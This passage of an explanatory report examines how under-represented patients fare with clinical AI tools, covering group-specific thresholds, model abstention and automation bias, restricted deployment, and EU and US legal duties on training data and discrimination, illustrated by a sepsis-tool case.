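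Choosing a threshold for a group also requires data from enough of its patients. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, discuss DermAssist, an app for skin conditions that Google released in Europe in 2021. The darkest skin type appeared in 46 of the 16,530 images used to train the underlying model and in one of the 4,146 used to validate it. One image is not enough to set a threshold, although Google said it had gathered more data before the launch.

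Vandersluis and Savulescu consider the possibility that the app produces many false alarms for people with dark skin because its developers wanted to avoid missing cancers. They argue that the app could still benefit these users if more of them saw a specialist and received effective treatment. In that case they would offer it to everyone, with accurate information about how well it works for each group.

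### Passing uncertain cases to a clinician

Some models abstain when they are uncertain, leaving the decision to a clinician. A common rule is to withhold the prediction unless the model gives one answer a high enough probability. This may spare under-represented patients unreliable advice. However, *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention creates a two-track process in which some people get decisions made with AI and others do not.

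Experiments outside medicine suggest that missing training data can cause this. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) describes removing examples of one category from the training data of models that could defer to a person. The rarer the category became, the larger its share of the deferred cases. In a test that sorted 25,000 tweets by whether they contained hate speech or offensive language, the rarest category sometimes made up all the deferred cases. The categories were answers the model could give, like a rare diagnosis, so the results may not fully apply to groups of patients.

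If clinicians take longer than the software, abstention also delays care. Suppose a model abstains on 10% of the 8,000 patients in group A and 40% of the 2,000 in group B, and each of these patients waits three hours for a specialist. The average delay is 18 minutes in group A and 72 minutes in group B, which makes up a fifth of all patients but half of the queue. Group B is worse off than group A, but no worse off than before the hospital bought the software. If the hospital has cut specialists' hours because it expected the software to do most of the work, however, group B may wait longer than it did before.

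Clinicians may also make different decisions when they know that a model has abstained. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to decide whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. The clinicians assessed three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either all the model's predictions or, in place of those likely to be wrong, a message that the model deferred to them.

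| Decisions where the model was likely to be wrong | Correct | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician without AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although the researchers had made them confirm that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software and by 2 points among those who had, which suggests that experience or training could help. But the researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often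 physicians.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the increase. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, whereas a deployed model would have to estimate its own uncertainty. They did not compare groups of patients or measure delay. Still, if a model abstains more often for under-represented patients, and clinicians undertreat when it abstains, those patients would suffer more of the harm.

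*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions could also misuse abstention by citing a model's uncertainty to justify deferring decisions on people they would prefer not to serve. A hospital that uses abstention should therefore publish how often the model abstains for each group and how long the patients whose decisions are deferred then wait.

### Restricting a tool to patients for whom it works

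The simplest way to avoid harm from bad predictions is to use a model only for the kinds of patients for whom it has been shown to work. Liu and colleagues give the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which was trained on data from three American healthcare systems. Hospitals across the country used it, and critics later found that it worked poorly outside those three systems.

Vandersluis and Savulescu defend restricted use with the example of a University of Cambridge tool that predicts the effect of breast cancer treatments. The tool was built with data from almost a million women. Men can also have breast cancer, but there is about one male patient for every hundred women, and hormonal differences make it risky to apply women's results to men. Offering the tool to men could have led to the wrong treatment, but withholding it until there was enough data on men would have denied it to many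 women without helping any man.

Dark-skinned patients with melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, are a harder case. Melanoma is also much rarer in them than in light-skinned patients, but past injustice has contributed to the shortage of data and their worse outcomes. The main objection to restricting a tool to light-skinned patients is that doing so would give a new benefit to the group already better off. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that worse-off patients deserve priority, but not so much that a hospital should deny others a large benefit when the denial would help nobody.

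Their reply depends on the excluded patients being no worse off than before. They consider restricted use easier to justify if these patients can get good care without the tool and if nobody could collect the missing data soon. They also want developers to explain the exclusion openly and gather the missing data urgently, with extra services for excluded patients in the meantime. They concede that letting companies sell a "majority" version could reduce their incentive to serve anyone else, so they want regulators to check the scientific reason for the exclusion and the plan to end it.

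By these standards, a hospital would have a weak case for excluding patients who speak little German because they were missing from the training data. They are missing partly because the hospital did not ask for their consent in a language they understood, which it could start doing within months. *Generalization*, an article on AI that patients use directly, similarly warns that excluding people on social rather than biological grounds can perpetuate injustice. Excluding everyone who refused to share their data would be even worse, because it would make access to the tool a reward for consenting.

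Before withholding a tool from a group, a hospital should compare it with the care the group would otherwise receive. Withholding eCARTv5 from patients with heart failure, for example, would have left them with the less accurate hand-calculated scores.

Restriction also requires staff to recognise whom to exclude. They can identify men with breast cancer, but the record does not show which patients share the doubts of those who refused. Software that detects unusual patients could in theory help, but Vandersluis and Savulescu cite research suggesting it may be unreliable. If a hospital cannot identify the patients at risk, the two authors favour delaying the tool for everyone until it works reasonably well for under-represented patients. A hospital can test whether it does by having the model calculate scores for a few months without showing them to staff, then comparing the scores with what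 happened to patients.

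## Legal duties on training data and discriminatory tools

Discrimination law has one test for when a hospital treats groups of patients differently, such as by restricting a tool to some patients or setting a different alarm threshold for them. It has a separate test for when a hospital uses one tool in the same way for everyone, which may still serve some groups worse.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

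Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin or sex. The formula that raised Black patients' estimated kidney function explicitly treated patients differently by race. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Using a single alarm threshold that detects 80% of cases of illness in one ethnic group and 60% in another could be indirect discrimination.

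In the European Union, the Race Equality Directive of 2000 requires national law to prohibit both direct and indirect discrimination in healthcare. A patient does not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. Once the patient presents facts that suggest discrimination, the hospital has to prove there was none. It can defend a neutral-looking practice by showing that the practice was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

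American law has become much less favourable to claims of indirect discrimination by race or national origin. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination on these grounds in programmes that receive federal money. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue under Title VI over disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination. Federal agencies could still act against it under their own regulations. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations with immediate effect. It will still consider statistical gaps, along with other evidence, as possible signs of intentional discrimination.

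The same change makes some corrections legally riskier. According to LeadingAge, an American association of non-profit care providers for older people, HHS also deleted a provision that let programmes give special consideration to race or national origin to reach groups they were not serving adequately. An American hospital that lowered an alarm threshold for one ethnic group could therefore face a claim of disparate treatment, even if the lower threshold made detection more equal. EU law is more permissive, because member states may allow measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. In either system, a hospital would probably face less legal risk if it improved the model for everyone or based the adjustment on a medical measurement.

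### Which missing patients the law protects

Neither legal system protects people from discrimination based on unmet information needs or uncertainty. These patients can bring a claim only if their situation overlaps with a protected characteristic.

| Why the patient is missing from the data | Possible ground in the EU | Possible ground in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks little of the local language | Ethnic origin | National origin |
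| Has dementia, deafness or another impairment | Disability, mainly under national law | Disability |
| Keeps HIV or a psychiatric illness private | Often disability, mainly under national law | Usually disability |
| Is over 80 and did not reply | Age, mainly under national law | Age |
| Is poor or has little education | None in the equality directives | None in federal health law |
| Distrusts insurers or had too little time to decide | None | None |

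Suppose two patients do not sign a consent form written in German, one because she cannot read German and the other because she fears what her insurer might learn. Both records are missing from the dataset, but only the first patient's reason is obviously linked to a protected ground. Many of the refusals in the German emergency departments would be hard to classify because the recorded reasons were ambiguous.

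The link between language and ethnic origin also needs evidence. In a 2017 case about a Danish car loan, the lender had asked customers born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association for extra identification. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was not ethnic discrimination, because birthplace alone does not determine ethnic origin. A patient therefore has a stronger claim with figures for Syrian patients, for example, than with figures for everyone who speaks little German.

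Some laws protect more people. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes language, social origin and property among its protected grounds, but it binds member states only when they apply EU law. Berlin's anti-discrimination law of 2020 includes language, chronic illness and social status, but it covers acts under public law, and hospitals usually treat patients under private contracts.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of training data

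Equality law applies when someone is put at a disadvantage. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also regulates a system's data before anyone uses the system. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of systems the Act classifies as high-risk to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

Developers must judge whether their data are representative against the system's intended purpose, the people on whom it will be used, and the place and setting of use. For example, the intended patients of a tool sold for all adult inpatients in Germany include people who need an interpreter. The Act sets no minimum share for any group. This fits the evidence that a group's share of the data is a poor guide to accuracy, but it leaves developers and regulators to argue over what is sufficient. A developer could avoid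 part of the problem by selling the tool only for patients who speak German, but the hospital would then have to decide how to care for everyone else.

Article 10 also requires developers to look for biases that could endanger health or lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to correct them, and identify gaps in the data. These duties cover more than representation, which matters because Ceccon and colleagues found that wrong labels generally did more harm than people missing from the data. They also point out that the law does not define how much effort to detect and correct bias is enough.

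Checking for bias may require data on ethnic origin or health, which EU data-protection law treats as especially sensitive. As adopted in 2024, Article 10 of the EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that an amendment published in July 2026 extends the legal basis for some of this processing. These rules do not oblige patients to disclose their ethnic origin or hospitals to hand over the records of people who refused.

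In December 2026, Article 10 does not yet bind any clinical decision-support system. The July amendment, which the National Law Review identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage.
- **2 August 2028** for products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The law firm Paul, Weiss names medical devices among them.

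Most commercial software that informs diagnosis or treatment belongs to the second group, because EU device law generally requires an outside body to assess it. Software that hospitals build for their own use may fall outside the high-risk rules, since device law can exempt it from that assessment. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect generally must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. The obligations that began on 2 December 2026 concern newly prohibited uses of AI and the labelling of AI-generated content.

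### Research with and without consent

A developer who wants more representative data also needs legal grounds to use it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, explicit consent is one of several grounds for processing health data. According to the GDPR's preamble, people may consent to broad areas of research when researchers cannot yet fully specify the purpose. Researchers can also process health data without consent if EU or national law allows it, the processing is necessary and proportionate, and there are safeguards such as replacing names with codes.

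Germany has used this option in its Health Data Use Act, which since 2024 has let hospitals reuse their own patients' records for research and quality assurance without consent. Hospitals generally still need consent or another legal basis to pass the records to anyone else. A German hospital may therefore be able to check how well a tool works for patients who never signed a broad consent form, even if an outside developer could not train the tool on their records. From 2029, the European Health Data Space's opt-out system should make more of these records available.

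American privacy law also allows researchers to use records without individual permission if an ethics or privacy board waives the requirement, as happened with eCARTv5, or if the identifying details have been removed. Under either system, obtaining the data lawfully does not make a tool trained on them lawful to use, because data protection and discrimination are separate legal questions.

### What is in force in the United States

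Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. In 2024 HHS issued a rule applying this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

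The rule bans hospitals from discriminating through their use of these tools. Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, sex or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

The two specific duties do not always cover discrimination caused by having too few patients from some groups in the training data. A sepsis model that uses only blood pressure, temperature and laboratory results may work badly for people with limited English if its training data included few of them, even though neither language nor national origin is an input. The general ban would still apply, but the hospital would have no specific duty to examine the model. Most models use age as an input, which does trigger the duties, but a hospital could then limit its check to age bias.

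| Federal requirement | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Section 1557's ban on discrimination through decision-support tools | In force |
| The 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity | Struck down in October 2025 |
| Disparate-impact provisions in HHS's Title VI regulations | Removed in July 2026 |
| Transparency rules for predictive tools in certified record software | In force until 28 December 2026 |

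A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the court struck down only provisions on gender identity and that the rest of the 2024 rule remains in force. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology reported that hospitals had to comply with the duties on decision-support tools by 1 May 2025, but that HHS had reorganised and taken down several online compliance resources.

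The July change may also weaken Section 1557. LeadingAge notes that HHS changed only its Title VI regulations, but the 2024 Section 1557 rule takes many of its specific prohibitions on race and national origin discrimination from those regulations. Deleting disparate impact from the Title VI regulations therefore probably removes part of the basis for prohibiting it under Section 1557.

The transparency rules come from a different part of HHS, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which certifies electronic record software. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, lists the main ones, including the tool's funder, intended patients, training data, validation and known limits. The required facts also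 cover which patients developers included in or excluded from the training data, which a hospital needs to know to understand exclusions at consent.

The office finalised the removal of this requirement in October 2026. The US GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, gives 28 December as the new rule's main effective date. Although the final rule still removes the requirement on predictive tools, it is narrower than the proposal. Covington (2026) reported that the proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, whereas the final rule removes 14.

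According to Nonalgorithmic, the office argued that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions, that compliance discouraged investment, and that safety was a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. Most commenters on the proposal opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the descriptions' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and check software. The office may be right about clinicians, but its argument does not address hospital staff's use of the descriptions, and many of the affected tools are not devices that the FDA reviews.

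### What developers, hospitals and clinicians have to do

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meet device-safety law now and Article 10 from 2027 or 2028 | Disclose the required facts until 28 December 2026, and afterwards what the contract requires; meet FDA rules if the tool is a device |
| Hospital | Avoid discrimination now; later also monitor high-risk systems and assign trained staff to oversee them | Avoid discrimination and make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce risks |
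| Clinician | Exercise professional judgement and follow the hospital's oversight rules | Exercise professional judgement; a practice that receives federal funds has Section 1557 duties of its own |

Developers control the training data, but Section 1557 generally does not apply to a software company that receives no federal money. A hospital can therefore be liable for a flaw that only its supplier can investigate, and the purchase contract is its best opportunity to obtain information about the training data.

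Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, written for the leaders of American health systems, proposes that they:

1. Set up governance before they deploy a tool.
2. Demand transparency from vendors.
3. Build equity into clinical workflows.
4. Make disparities visible.

Runquist assigns specific decisions to specific leadership roles and supplies a checklist for use before a purchase, sample contract clauses, and criteria for deciding whether a model should keep race or ancestry as an input. Runquist also offers a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that mainly serve poor or uninsured patients. The proposals put existing frameworks into practice, and Runquist does not claim that they have reduced disparities. The evidence behind them mostly concerns bias against Black patients, so a hospital worried about language-related bias would need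 to add its own questions.

A hospital could ask the developer how many patients dropped out at each stage of consent, whether anyone offered them an interpreter, and how many cases in the test data come from patients who needed one. The contract could require the developer to provide the same figures after every update. It could also let the hospital test the tool on its own patients, publish the results and stop paying if the developer doesn't correct a serious gap.

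Nonalgorithmic similarly argues for writing the 31 facts into contracts and adds that hospitals should record how often staff override a tool. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but 84% were approved after human review. A hospital that kept such records by patients' language could see whether clinicians correct a tool's mistakes equally often for all patients.

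Many hospitals do not yet check for bias in this way. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, cites a study in which only 44% of American hospitals assessed bias locally, although they used models from the suppliers of their patient-record software.

### A tool that misses illness in patients who speak little of the local language

Suppose a hospital uses a commercial sepsis tool trained only on the records of patients who consented, and nobody asked patients who needed an interpreter for consent. An audit finds that the tool detects 400 of 500 cases (80%) among patients fluent in the local language and 60 of 100 (60%) among those who are not. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 10 to 30 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. One of the 40 patients missed in the second group, a Syrian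 man, receives antibiotics six hours late and suffers lasting kidney damage.

In an EU country, he could bring a claim in December 2026 for indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin. He would have to show that using the tool put Syrian patients, or another identifiable ethnic group, at a particular disadvantage. He would not have to prove that the consent procedure caused the gap, because he could challenge the hospital's use of the tool whatever made it inaccurate.

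His main difficulty would be getting the figures. EU equality law gives claimants no general right to see them, but the Court of Justice held in 2012 that judges may take into account a refusal to disclose information. If the figures suggested discrimination, the hospital would have to justify its practice. It could argue that the tool finds more sepsis in every group than nurses do without it. That is a good reason to keep using the tool, but not to leave the gap uncorrected if the hospital could have had nurses do extra checks on the patients it serves badly.

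If the tool came onto the market after August 2028, the developer would also have to satisfy Article 10. A regulator could demand the developer's data documentation and require corrections even if no patient had been harmed. The developer would struggle to show that data with no patients who needed an interpreter were sufficiently representative of all adult inpatients. A breach of Article 10 would not automatically entitle the patient to compensation.

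In the United States, a private claim based on the 20-point gap would probably fail. The claimant would have to prove intentional discrimination based on national origin, and buying a tool with a hidden flaw doesn't meet that standard. His case would be stronger if managers had seen the audit and done nothing, because some courts treat deliberate indifference to a known violation as intent. Unfortunately, this means a hospital that never measures the gap leaves less evidence against itself.

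He could also complain to HHS, which can investigate under Section 1557 without a lawsuit. The 2024 rule also requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access to their programmes. If nobody provided an interpreter when he tried to describe his symptoms, that would be easier to prove than a flaw in the model. The rule's definition of a health programme includes research, so he might also challenge the consent procedure that excluded people like him. Winning that claim would not show that the exclusion caused his injury.

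To get compensation for the kidney damage in either legal system, he would need to link it to the missed alarm. If the tool had worked as well for his group as for fluent speakers, it would have missed 20 of the 100 cases instead of 40. On these figures alone, there is a 50% chance that it missed his case because of this gap. American civil courts generally require a probability above 50%, and German courts normally require the judge to be convinced. He would also need medical evidence that earlier antibiotics would have saved his kidneys.

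A negligence claim might be simpler. The patient would argue that a competent clinician would have recognised the sepsis without an alarm, or that a careful hospital would not have relied on the tool after seeing the audit. He would still have to prove that the delay caused the damage, but not that he belongs to a protected group. A patient who spoke the language fluently and withheld his data because of doubts about insurers would have the same negligence claim if the tool failed him, but almost certainly no discrimination claim in either legal system.
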